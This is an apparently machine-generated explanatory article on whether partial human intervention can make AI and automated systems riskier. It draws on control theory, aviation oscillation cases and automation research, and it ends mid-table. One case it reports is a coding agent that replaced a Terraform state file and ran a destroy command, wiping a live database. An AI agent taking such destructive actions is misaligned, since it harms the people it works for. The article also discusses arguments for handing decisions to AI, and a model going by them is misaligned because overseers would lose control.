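# Partial Human Intervention in Advanced AI Systems: Whether It Can Increase Risk, and How to Test Oversight for This Effect

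## What is partial human intervention, and who says it can raise risk?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch an automated system and step in when they judge that it is going wrong. Many interventions are partial, meaning that the person corrects one output or pauses one process while the rest of the system keeps running. Researchers have studied the hazards of such arrangements for decades in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. This research now extends to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long series of actions with little supervision.

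A case from February 2026 has most of the features of a partial human intervention that raises risk. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to put a website online. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a "state file" listing the ones it manages. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, recounted in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that this file was still on an old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev noticed, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Then he fetched the old state file and gave it to the agent for comparison, but the agent replaced the current file with it. When the agent could not finish the deletion piece by piece, it ran a command that destroys everything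 listed in the state file, which now included a live course platform holding two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff restored the database about 24 hours later.

Each of Grigorev's corrections was sensible on its own. But the deletion went ahead on the assumption that Terraform was tracking only the duplicates, which had stopped being true when the old file arrived.

The case is mixed evidence that stepping in is dangerous. Grigorev saw that the agent was about to run the destroy command and let it proceed, so one more intervention would have saved the platform. He blames his own over-reliance on the agent, while Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. He has since taken more control, reviewing every Terraform plan and running the commands himself. An earlier human decision also contributed to the loss. The agent had recommended keeping the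 new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

### Terms, and four ways of being partial

An *intervention* is any human action that changes what a running system does: a correction, an override, an interruption, a stop or a takeover. An *override* replaces the system's output or action with the human's own. In a *full takeover*, the human takes all control and disengages the automation. A *partial intervention* changes some of the system's behaviour, or changes it temporarily, and leaves the rest of the automation active.

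A *safe state* is a condition that people can leave a system in without it causing harm. A parked car is in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight is not and has none close by, so stopping immediately is sometimes not an option. Grigorev did have a safe state within reach, because with the agent halted, the duplicate resources would have cost some money but destroyed nothing.

Interventions can be partial in four ways, and Grigorev's had something of each.

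An intervention may cover only part of the system. Grigorev cancelled the build, but Terraform had already created some of the resources, and the agent could still delete resources. Similarly, a radiologist who rewrites one AI-generated report does not change the next report from the same tool.

A partial intervention may be temporary. The agent paused while Grigorev asked a question and gave new instructions, then resumed. Plans and records from before the pause carry over, whether or not they still apply.

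An intervention may rest on incomplete information. Grigorev did not notice the agent unpacking the archive that contained the old file. This is a looser sense of "partial", since a person can take over completely and still not know what is going on. It belongs here because someone who corrects one step usually sees less of the whole task than someone who has been doing the work.

Finally, partial intervention may leave the human and the machine acting on the same thing. The agent was still deleting when Grigorev, who thought the clean-up had finished, supplied the second state file. Terraform used that file to determine what to delete.

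### When oversight counts as effective

Whether an intervention was good depends on what oversight is meant to achieve. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a working definition that came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They describe oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system and to intervene when judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. The goal is to sufficiently reduce the risks of using that system for a specific task. They assess its effectiveness by "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms", so oversight that doesn't reduce harm is ineffective even if a human was present and intervened often.

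The definition does not specify the baseline from which harm has to fall. In one of the paper's examples, an AI tool scans head images for bleeding, frontline doctors act on its flags, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The radiologist may well catch bleeds that would be missed if the tool were used without an audit. But the audited arrangement might be better or worse than having doctors read every scan without the tool. Any statement that oversight lowers or raises risk therefore depends on a *comparator*, which may be no intervention, a full stop or a full takeover.

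Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. In "handover", people take control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. (In the public dispute described below, "handover" instead means people giving control to AI.) In error detection, people spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In "synergy", people override the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that human and AI together do better than either would alone. Synergy is the only one of the three that Gaube and colleagues describe as reducing the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

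They acknowledge that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, especially where the overseer's means of control are insufficient. They include the harm an incorrect intervention could do among the factors that decide whether intervening is feasible. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. They treat these risks as a reason to design oversight better and check whether it works, and do not recommend that humans step back.

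Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, put the point more sharply. They discuss "human in the loop" systems, in which a person supplies a decision or an approval inside an otherwise automated process. Sometimes, they argue, the person is there to tick a box, and nobody has built the system to make use of independent judgement. Such problems can make these set-ups "less useful or even harmful, depending on the design and context". The qualification carries a good deal of weight. Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can provide effective control, and ask whoever builds such a system to give a substantive argument that this one does. (Their vocabulary differs from the one used here: they call real-time intervention "control" and keep "oversight" mostly for review after the fact and for governance.)

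### Three claims about risk

People who worry about partial intervention may mean any of three things, which differ enormously in how much evidence they require.

The *weak claim* is that some partial interventions do more harm than either leaving the system alone or stopping it. One good case is enough to prove this. Grigorev's case probably qualifies, because the agent would most likely have kept building an unneeded copy of the infrastructure if left alone, although nobody can rerun the events to check.

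The *average claim* concerns one particular oversight arrangement, meaning the whole set-up of people, information, powers, interface and rules for stepping in. It holds that this arrangement raises expected harm. Let p(s) be the probability of a situation s, h(A, s) the harm in that situation under arrangement A, and h(C, s) the harm under the comparator C. The average claim is then

Σ p(s) × h(A, s) > Σ p(s) × h(C, s)

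where each sum runs over all the situations that the system will meet. Estimating the two sides is a problem in its own right, but the formula already makes clear that a bad outcome counts in proportion to both its size and its probability.

The *strong claim* is that partial intervention is generally worse than none, so people should hand over control.

The weak claim can be true while the strong one is false. Suppose an overseer intervenes 1,000 times. In 950 cases the intervention prevents one unit of harm, and in the other 50 it adds ten units. The weak claim is true because some interventions add harm. But the overseer has prevented 950 units and added 500, so oversight has reduced harm by 450 units overall, and the strong claim, which concerns the average effect, is false.

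If each bad intervention instead added 20 units of harm, together they would add 1,000 units. Oversight would then increase harm by 50 units overall, and the average claim would be true of this arrangement. Counting the helpful and harmful interventions would miss this, because 95% of them would still help. The strong claim still would not follow. If a clearer display or a stricter rule prevented half of the bad interventions without affecting the good ones, the added harm would fall to 500 units and oversight would again reduce harm overall. To support the strong claim, someone would have to show that nearly every arrangement people could realistically build has the same defect.

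The argument also leaves out other options. Even if partial intervention were worse than none almost everywhere, people could still stop the system, take it over completely or decline to switch it on. Handing over control is right only if the AI running alone also does less harm than those alternatives. That requires a judgement about how good the AI is, which evidence about clumsy interventions cannot settle.

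### The dispute of November 2026

The strong claim matters in practice because people in the AI industry are arguing about handing decisions to machines. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by the US news outlet Axios on 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) described a view that unnamed sources called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more intelligent than humans. Mills reported that some employees had come to agree that people will hand authority to such systems and in many cases should. Supporters argue that if an AI has proved better than every human at curing illness or averting disasters, it is unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to keep it from taking charge. They cite driverless cars, arguing that people should drive far less if statistics show the cars to be safer than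 human drivers.

That reasoning depends on the average claim, which the statistics it cites do not establish. They compare the machine alone with the human alone, but oversight combines the machine with a human who can step in. A car that is safer than human drivers might be safer still or less safe with a remote operator able to halt it, and comparing it with human drivers doesn't show which. Anyone arguing for handing over decisions in general to reduce harm would need the same result in nearly every field, which amounts to the strong claim.

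Mills also recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the *New York Times* in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake, though society would need time to adapt. This position requires the average claim to hold only in those cases, where letting humans override the AI would have to cause more deaths than it prevented. It implies nothing about other uses of AI. Amodei has also said, in remarks that Mills quotes, that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

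Amodei replied on the day of the report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a particular task from start to finish. He rejects AI government because it would sacrifice legitimacy and self-determination. That objection does not depend on any of the three claims, and it would hold even if government by AI did less harm.

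Amodei's position varies by task. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that he thinks more autonomy for AI is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives, with driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as his examples. To the extent that this autonomy means removing a human's power to step in, his view requires the average claim to hold for each task where he favors more autonomy. However, he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). This view presupposes that human supervision lowers the risk.

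Axios stood by its reporting. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and finds more explicit statements from other Anthropic leaders.

Two rivals had already defended human control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", as The Straits Times reported. Both men reject the strong claim's conclusion but could still accept the weak claim. Altman's objection, like Amodei's, is about what people would lose even if the AI did the job well. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further at the end of the month. *OpenAI wants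 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they wanted AI labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), relayed a report that Wang finds it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without constraint. This is a worry that human control would fail, whereas the claims about partial intervention are that it can take effect and increase risk as a result.

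None of these remarks relies on the idea that partial human intervention destabilises an AI system. People in the industry who expect handover tend to give other reasons. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who opposes handover, told a Harvard audience in October that his industry shares an "intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an AI lab employee who saw no other option once superintelligence exists and preferred rule by AI to everyone dying.

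Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, comes closest in wording to the claim that partial intervention can raise risk. Mowshowitz objects that people already leave some decisions to AI whenever they run a coding agent, and judges the proposed alternatives to handover to be either worse or "severely unstable". But this instability belongs to long-term plans for keeping humans in charge of superintelligence, not to a system that goes wrong because its operator corrected it halfway. Mowshowitz also does not conclude that people should give up control. The only alternative to handover that Mowshowitz considers less doomed is not to build superintelligent AI at all.

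## How can a human correction make a stable automatic system unstable?

Engineers use "unstable" in a narrower sense than Mowshowitz does. A system is *stable* if disturbances die away and *unstable* if they grow. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable because it rolls back after a nudge, but if it is balanced on top of an upturned bowl, a nudge sends it rolling farther and farther away.

Many automatic systems stay stable through *feedback*. They measure how far they are from where they should be, apply a correction and measure again. A thermostat does this with temperature, and a driver does it with the car's position in its lane. The *gain* is the strength of the correction for a given error. A driver who turns the wheel two degrees for every ten centimetres of drift has twice the gain of a driver who turns it one degree. Raising the gain removes errors faster up to a point, beyond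 which each correction overshoots so far that the next error is larger than the last.

A person who corrects an automatic system becomes part of its feedback loop, because they see an error, act on it, see the result and act again. The person and the automation form a new system, which can be unstable even if the automation alone was stable. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, offers several explanations. The person may correct too late, or control may pass back and forth too often. The automation may build up a large command while the person is holding the controls, or the person and the automation may work against each other.

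### Correcting too late

Let x(t) be the error at step t. At each step someone subtracts a correction of strength k, working from information that is d steps old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

If nobody corrects the error, k is zero and the error does not change. If someone corrects it with k = 0.8 and no delay, each step removes 80% of the remaining error. The table shows how delay changes the effect of the same correction when an error of 10 appears at step 0.

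| Step | k = 0.8, no delay | k = 0.8, one step late | k = 0.8, two steps late | k = 0.3, two steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −14.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 | −1.1 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | −10.8 | −2.3 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 | −2.6 |
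| 9 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 12.9 | −2.3 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 | −1.6 |

With a delay of two steps, the first correction arrives at step 3 and cuts the error to 2. Two more corrections of 8 follow, because they are based on the error at steps 1 and 2, when it was still 10. They push the error to −14. The swings then grow, from 15.6 at step 6 to 21.5 at step 10 and 32.0 at step 15. With a delay of one step, the error also overshoots, but its swings shrink from 7.6 to 5.5 to 3.8.

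The error dies away only if

0 < k < 2·sin(π / (2(2d+1)))

The upper limit on k is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step and about 0.62 with two. At this limit, the error oscillates without growing or shrinking. If the error moves through an angle θ of its cycle at each step, its largest change in one step is 2·sin(θ/2) times the amplitude, and k must equal that factor. The correction sustains the oscillation only if the delay plus half a step is exactly a quarter of a cycle. For a delay of d steps, this means θ = π/(2d+1), so the limit is 2·sin(π/(4d+2)). *Optimality and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting* (2022), a mathematical study, gives the same expression, written with a cosine, as a stability limit.

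Someone who is two steps late can still help. With k = 0.3 the error shrinks, whereas doing nothing leaves it at 10. With k = 0.8 the same person, with the same information, does worse than doing nothing. Delay lowers the maximum safe strength of correction, so people who know they are late should correct more gently.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

Aviation has the best-documented human cases of this problem. In a *pilot-induced oscillation*, the pilot's own efforts to control the aircraft keep it swinging. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, identifies such an event by an oscillation in which some part of the aircraft's motion, such as its pitch, is about half a cycle out of step with the pilot's inputs. The swings also have to be large enough for the pilot to notice and for the task to suffer, since small ones are common and harmless. (Oscillations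 of this kind were involved in the deaths on Olympic Airways Flight 3838 in 1999, which a later section covers.)

The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes a kind of instability that occurs only when a pilot tries to control the aircraft. Under its flight control system alone, the aircraft would ordinarily remain stable. The Council avoids calling this instability "induced" because the word implies that the pilot is to blame.

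One of its cases is a 1960 flight of the T-38 training jet. The jet's automatic system for damping its motion started a small, fast oscillation in pitch while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The pilot switched off the pitch damping and tried to counter the motion by hand. An oscillation of 1.2 cycles per second then developed, reaching about 5 g in each direction within about one cycle and then 8 g, close to the airframe's limit. It ended when the pilot stopped trying to control it.

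At that frequency half a cycle lasts about 0.4 seconds, so a lag of a few tenths of a second is enough to put a correction badly out of step. The automation was already going wrong, so the case doesn't show that the pilot should have left it alone. Switching it off and letting the motion die away would probably have worked, since the aircraft recovered once the pilot let go.

Delay is especially dangerous when it increases as the person corrects harder. The motors that move an aircraft's control surfaces have a top speed, and if the pilot demands faster movement, the surfaces fall behind. Pulling harder therefore increases both the gain and the lag. In the worked example, going from k = 0.5 with a delay of one step to k = 0.8 with a delay of two steps makes a stable system unstable. Klyde's main case is a 1959 flight of the X-15 rocket plane, which went into a severe oscillation even though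 standard measures that ignore this speed limit predicted good handling. According to the National Research Council, most of the severe events with flight recordings involve the same limit, and in most of them the pilots reported that the onset was sudden, so an aircraft can fly very well until the oscillation starts.

The remedies fit the theory. Klyde notes that pilots can easily end milder oscillations by loosening their control, which lowers the gain. Severe ones are harder to escape because the pilot becomes locked into the behaviour that sustains them and may misread what is happening. For example, the test pilot of a YF-22 fighter that crashed in 1992 thought the flight control system had failed. Klyde and colleagues built a device that weakens the pilot's commands when the control surfaces fall behind them, and warns the pilot through forces on the stick. When NASA and industry test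 pilots flew it in a Learjet that can imitate other aircraft, using both functions together significantly reduced losses of control.

This evidence shows that a human correction can destabilise a machine, but gives little indication of how often it happens. The National Research Council describes severe events as rare. They require a trigger, an aircraft with unfavourable characteristics and a task that demands tight control, which most flying doesn't. How often these events occur in ordinary service is unknown, because many aircraft lack the recorders needed to recognise one. The Council traces most severe events to the design of the aircraft. An analyst can often work out afterwards what the pilot should have done, but the pilot usually could not have worked it out in time.

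*Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior* (McRuer, 1995) lists sudden transitions in the pilot or the aircraft as another cause of these oscillations, alongside excessive lag and unsuitable gain. The National Research Council counts manual takeovers among the possible triggers, so a change of controller can be hazardous even when the human responds without delay.

### Switching back and forth

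A system that is stable under either of two controllers can become unstable when control alternates between them. Suppose a machine can have a temperature error and a pressure error. Controller A removes both errors in one step, but removing a pressure error creates a temperature error twice as large. Controller B also removes both, but removing a temperature error creates a pressure error twice as large.

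Either controller, if left alone, brings both errors to zero within two steps. Suppose an operator sees a temperature error of 1 and switches to B, which specializes in temperature. B leaves a pressure error of 2. The operator then switches to A, which leaves a temperature error of 4, and after two more switches the error is 16. Each switch is a sensible response to the displayed error, but the error doubles every time. Leaving B in charge for one more step would have brought the error to zero.

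Waiting works because each controller needs time to settle the system after a switch. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) explains this in terms of energy. Each switch adds energy, and slow switching gives the stable controllers time to dissipate it. The time one controller stays active is called the *dwell time*, and a short calculation shows how long it has to be.

Let V measure how far the system is from its target. Two numbers matter:

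- γ (gamma) is the decay rate. While one controller stays in charge, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt).
- ν (nu) is the largest factor by which V can rise at a switch. The machine itself need not jump. V is higher because a state that is nearly settled for one controller can be far from settled for the next.

If control switches every τ seconds, then over each interval V is multiplied by at most ν·e^(−γτ). This is below 1 if

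τ > ln(ν) / γ

With ν = 4 and γ = 0.5 per second, the dwell time must exceed 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. If delay slows the decay to 0.3 per second, the required time rises to about 4.6 seconds. If delay reduces the decay rate to zero, no dwell time is long enough. To guarantee that such a system settles, Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* likewise requires both an upper bound on the delays and a lower bound on the dwell time.

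Some gaps between switches can be shorter than this. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching among stable linear systems preserves stability if it is slow enough on average. Their condition allows a fixed number of switches, N₀, in quick succession, plus at most one more for every τ seconds that pass.

Such a burst can still cause a large temporary increase in V. With ν = 4, four quick switches can multiply V by up to 256, and at a decay rate of 0.5 per second V then takes about 11 seconds to return to its earlier value. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a waiting time is long enough for stability if it separates every two consecutive switches, but not if it is only the average. Someone reviewing a log that reports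 only the average time between human interventions could therefore miss the dangerous ones.

### A shared stability budget

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply this mathematics to AI agents that control physical machines. Their agent can adjust its own settings, switch between controllers, call on outside tools, rearrange its workflow and revise its goals, all while the machine is running. Each of these uses up part of the same margin. With simplified symbols, the system is stable if

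γ > L₁·ρ + L₂·η + β·D + ln(ν₁)/τ₁ + ln(ν₂)/τ₂

The left side is the decay rate when nothing else changes. On the right, ρ is the speed at which the agent adjusts its settings, η is the speed at which it revises its goals and design, and D is the total delay. L₁, L₂ and β measure how sensitive the system is to ρ, η and D. The last two terms account for the stability lost by switching controllers and rearranging the workflow, where τ₁ and τ₂ are the average times between such changes.

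With γ = 0.5 and ν = 4 again, switching every four seconds uses ln(4)/4, or about 0.35, of the shared budget. A delay that uses 0.2 would also fit the budget on its own. Together they use about 0.55, which exceeds the budget, so stability is no longer guaranteed. Eslami and Yu point out that when several agents control different terms, none of them can check the condition alone. A similar problem could arise if a human overseer sets how often to step in, the automation sets how fast it adapts, and neither has information about how much of the budget the other has used.

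Eslami and Yu tested the theory on a simulated system with two stable modes. Using ν = 2.2 and γ = 0.609, they predicted that the system would need a dwell time of 1.30 seconds when there was no delay or adaptation. In the simulation, it became unstable at dwell times below about 1.2 seconds. This is close to the prediction and consistent with the theory, which guarantees stability above 1.30 seconds but doesn't rule it out below. However, a figure caption in the paper puts the onset of instability at about 1.35 seconds, which would mean that some runs were unstable where the theory guarantees stability. Longer delays raised the required dwell time, as the theory implies.

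Their test of the full budget is weaker. It compares two cases. In one, the total was 0.217 under the budget and the system settled. In the other, the total exceeded the budget by 4.662 and the system diverged; adaptation alone used 2.8 against a budget of 0.609. These cases are too far apart to show how well the budget predicts instability near the boundary.

Real hardware can remain stable under frequent switching. In *Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks with Mode Changes* (2019), Baumann, Mager and colleagues balanced poles on moving carts through a network of 20 wireless devices, with updates every 20 to 50 milliseconds. Their system changed safely between tasks as it ran, and it tolerated more frequent changes in exchange for less precise control.

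Switching between controllers can improve performance. Efimov, Panteley and Loría (2009), in *Robust output stabilization*, consider one controller that reaches the target quickly and another that overshoots less. They designed supervisors that switch between such controllers to get some of both advantages, using minimum hold times or separated switching thresholds to keep the whole system stable. Careful switching can also stabilise a system when each controller is unstable on its own. The theory therefore gives no general reason to avoid changing who is in control, but changing too often for the system to settle, or at the wrong moments, can make it unstable.

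### The command that builds up during an override

Many controllers contain an *integrator*, which adds up the error over time and keeps raising the command while any error remains. This lets a heater hold a room at exactly its target temperature on a cold day, when a correction based only on the current error would fade before the room reached the target. But the integrator can cause problems when a person overrides the controller's output and leaves the controller running.

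Suppose an oven stays at its target temperature with 40 units of heat. An operator holds the heat at 30 units for 30 seconds, and the oven sits 2 degrees below target. The controller has no effect on the heat during this time, but its integrator continues to add up the error. With an integral gain of 0.1 units per degree per second, it adds

2 × 30 × 0.1 = 6 units

When the operator hands control back, the heat jumps from 30 units to 46, which is 6 more than the 40 needed to hold the target. More error accumulates while the oven warms up. The controller can remove the surplus only by letting the oven run too hot, and removing those first 6 units takes 30 seconds at 2 degrees above target. Engineers call this *integrator wind-up*.

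A single episode usually causes one overshoot rather than lasting instability, but the overshoot can be harmful if it crosses a safety limit, and it can prompt the operator to step in again. If the operator again holds the heat by hand while the oven is too hot, the integrator winds down instead, and the next handback starts with too little heat. This problem is specific to partial intervention. Full takeover avoids it, as long as someone resets the controller before it resumes.

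The standard remedy is *bumpless transfer*. While the operator is in control, the controller keeps adjusting its integrator so that the command it would give matches the operator's. In the example, the controller would restart at 30 units and, with the oven 2 degrees low, initially add 0.2 units per second. Freezing the integrator would be simpler and prevent the extra 6 units, but the heat would still jump from 30 to 40 when the operator handed back control.

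Bumpless transfer makes the handback smooth, but the oven recovers more slowly, and the controller starts from whatever setting the operator left, even if that setting was wrong.

A person can also face a sudden change when an automatic system disconnects. The National Research Council lists disconnecting an autopilot while the aircraft is out of trim as one trigger for pilot-induced oscillation. An out-of-trim aircraft needs a steady control force to stay on course, and the pilot suddenly has to supply the force that the autopilot had been supplying.

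### Pushing against each other

A person and an automatic system can also act on the same actuator, the part that carries out the command, such as a valve or a control surface. This can cause instability even when both are correcting toward the same target. In the delay example, a correction that arrives one step late is stable up to a gain of 1. If a person and a machine each correct the same error with a gain of 0.6, either correction would be stable alone, but together they apply a gain of 1.2 and the error grows.

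If the person and the automation have different targets, the conflict between them may be invisible. Suppose the person tries to hold a quantity at 10 while the automation is set to hold it at 0. Each applies integral control with a gain of 0.1, so each command keeps growing in strength as long as its error remains. The quantity settles at 5, leaving an error of 5 on each side. The person's command then rises by 0.5 units per second, and the automation's falls at the same rate. After 30 seconds they are pushing with 15 units each in opposite directions, but the quantity hasn't moved. If the person now lets go, the automation's 15 units act unopposed.

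Aircraft have a version of this problem. Systems that damp an aircraft's motion may use the same control surfaces as the pilot, and the National Research Council warns that this can substantially reduce the pilot's authority over them. A pilot who doesn't know that the surfaces are already at their limits may command more than they can produce, and this mismatch makes it harder for the pilot to understand what the aircraft is doing. In some older aircraft, the stick resisted when the hydraulics could not keep up, but electronic controls do not provide that cue by themselves.

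Industrial control systems can avoid the conflict by letting only one controller command each valve at a time. *Model based MIN/MAX override control of centrifugal compressor systems* (Schulze and Richter, 2023) studies compressors that must keep their flow above a minimum, because below it the air flow becomes violently unstable and can wreck the machine. One main controller regulates the pressure, and others take over when the compressor nears a limit. A selector switches between them when the outgoing and incoming controllers would give the same command, so the valve doesn't jump.

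Overrides still disturb this system because each one changes the state that the compressor is heading for. Schulze and Richter show that the error therefore can't remain arbitrarily small, but that it stays within known bounds if every controller is stable near its own target, the changes of target are small enough and enough time passes between overrides. They demonstrated the scheme on a model of a compressor. The overrides are automatic, and the designers know every controller in advance. A person who takes over a valve may do so at any time, and may not match the previous command. Still, the result shows that overriding a controller isn't inherently destabilising, even in a machine operating near a dangerous limit.

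### From machines to people and AI agents

The dwell-time condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. A system that needs 2.8 seconds between switches according to the formula may be stable when control switches every two seconds, because the formula assumes the worst possible jump at every switch. Eslami and Yu call their combined result conservative for a similar reason. Della Rossa and Tanwani give conditions for average dwell times that are both necessary and sufficient, but applying them requires a mathematical model of each controller. Failing the simple test is a reason to examine an oversight arrangement more closely, but it doesn't prove that the arrangement is dangerous.

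Applying Eslami and Yu's result to human overrides takes an additional inference, because in their framework the AI does the switching and a human is only a source of outside signals. They leave the ambiguity of human language for later work. The arithmetic of jumps and decay doesn't depend on who makes the switch, so it can also apply to human overrides. But it assumes that the system is stable under each controller alone, which may not be true when the controller is a person. The T-38 oscillated because the pilot was in the loop, and a longer dwell time under the pilot's control would have prolonged the danger. We therefore need to know whether a human can control the system before asking how long they should stay in control.

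The theory suggests hypotheses about AI agents built on language models, but it doesn't yield predictions. Eslami and Yu leave methods for estimating the necessary constants to future work, and there appear to be no published measurements of them. It is also unclear what the constants would describe. An aircraft's pitch error is a number that can shrink at a measurable rate, but there is no agreed measure of how far an agent is from doing its task properly. Some of an agent's mistakes don't fade with time or involve any oscillation, such as when Grigorev's agent destroyed the course platform's infrastructure.

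The hypotheses are still specific enough to test. If delay matters for agents as it does for aircraft, a strong correction based on an outdated view of the task should do more harm than a small one. Several interventions in quick succession should do more harm than the same number spread out. A paused agent should do better if someone updates its record of what changed during the pause before it resumes, which is the closest equivalent of bumpless transfer. A person and an agent editing the same files at once should sometimes do worse than either would alone.

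## Why does automation surprise the people who step in?

The stability formulas treat a person's gain and delay as fixed numbers, but both depend on what the person was doing beforehand. Someone who has been steering a machine usually corrects it sooner and more accurately than someone who has been watching it steer itself. Psychologists and engineers have spent decades studying people who watch automation, mostly in process plants and cockpits. One hazard they describe is the *automation surprise*, in which the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do what the operator expected.

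### Watching without acting

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the human's part harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators still have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, but automation makes them worse at both tasks.

Monitoring is hard because people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't ensure they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more factors, the operator can't check each decision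 in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller keeps a tank full by adjusting an inlet valve, and a growing leak forces it to open the valve by another five percentage points every minute. If the valve starts 40% open, the water stays at the right level for 12 minutes. By then the valve is fully open, so the level begins to drop, and an operator who was watching only the level takes over a system with no spare capacity.

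Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and Bainbridge singled out gain and timing, or how strongly to correct and when. Experienced operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one and "may set the process into oscillation". They may have to wait for the result of each action before choosing the next. If a reading looks wrong, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the correction.

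They also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation within seconds can't do this. The problem is worst when the process can't be brought to a safe state quickly. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge proposed doing it automatically.

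Bainbridge relied on earlier studies and didn't measure how much awareness automation costs. Endsley and Kiris (1995) did, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Their participants made route decisions in a car navigation task, with or without a computer adviser. There were five conditions:

- The person decided alone.
- The computer recommended a route and the person decided.
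- The computer chose a route and acted if the person agreed.
- The computer acted unless the person vetoed its choice.
- The computer acted with no human involvement.

The computer then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had been deciding manually. They could still report the basic facts, but they had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from active to passive processing of information. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who have stopped taking part in a task are slower to resume it.

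The loss was smaller when people kept some part in the decisions, and the people who had done the least were the least ready to take over. This complicates any general argument against partial human involvement.

Automation also appears to weaken people's sense of having caused an outcome. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a French simulator experiment in which participants changed an aircraft's heading to avoid a conflict, with different amounts of the procedure automated. As automation increased, they judged the interval between their final keypress and the feedback to be longer, which psychologists interpret as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. This measure is indirect, and it doesn't show that people with a weaker sense of agency intervene badly.

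### Misreading the mode

A *mode* is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. With caps lock on, for example, the same key types a capital letter instead of a lowercase one. *Mode confusion* occurs when an operator believes the automation is in one mode but it is actually in another. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding how it behaves and predicting what will happen next.

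Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested for these difficulties with 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had experience flying the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while an instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. During the flight, the experimenters introduced failures and asked the pilots what the automation would do.

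| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
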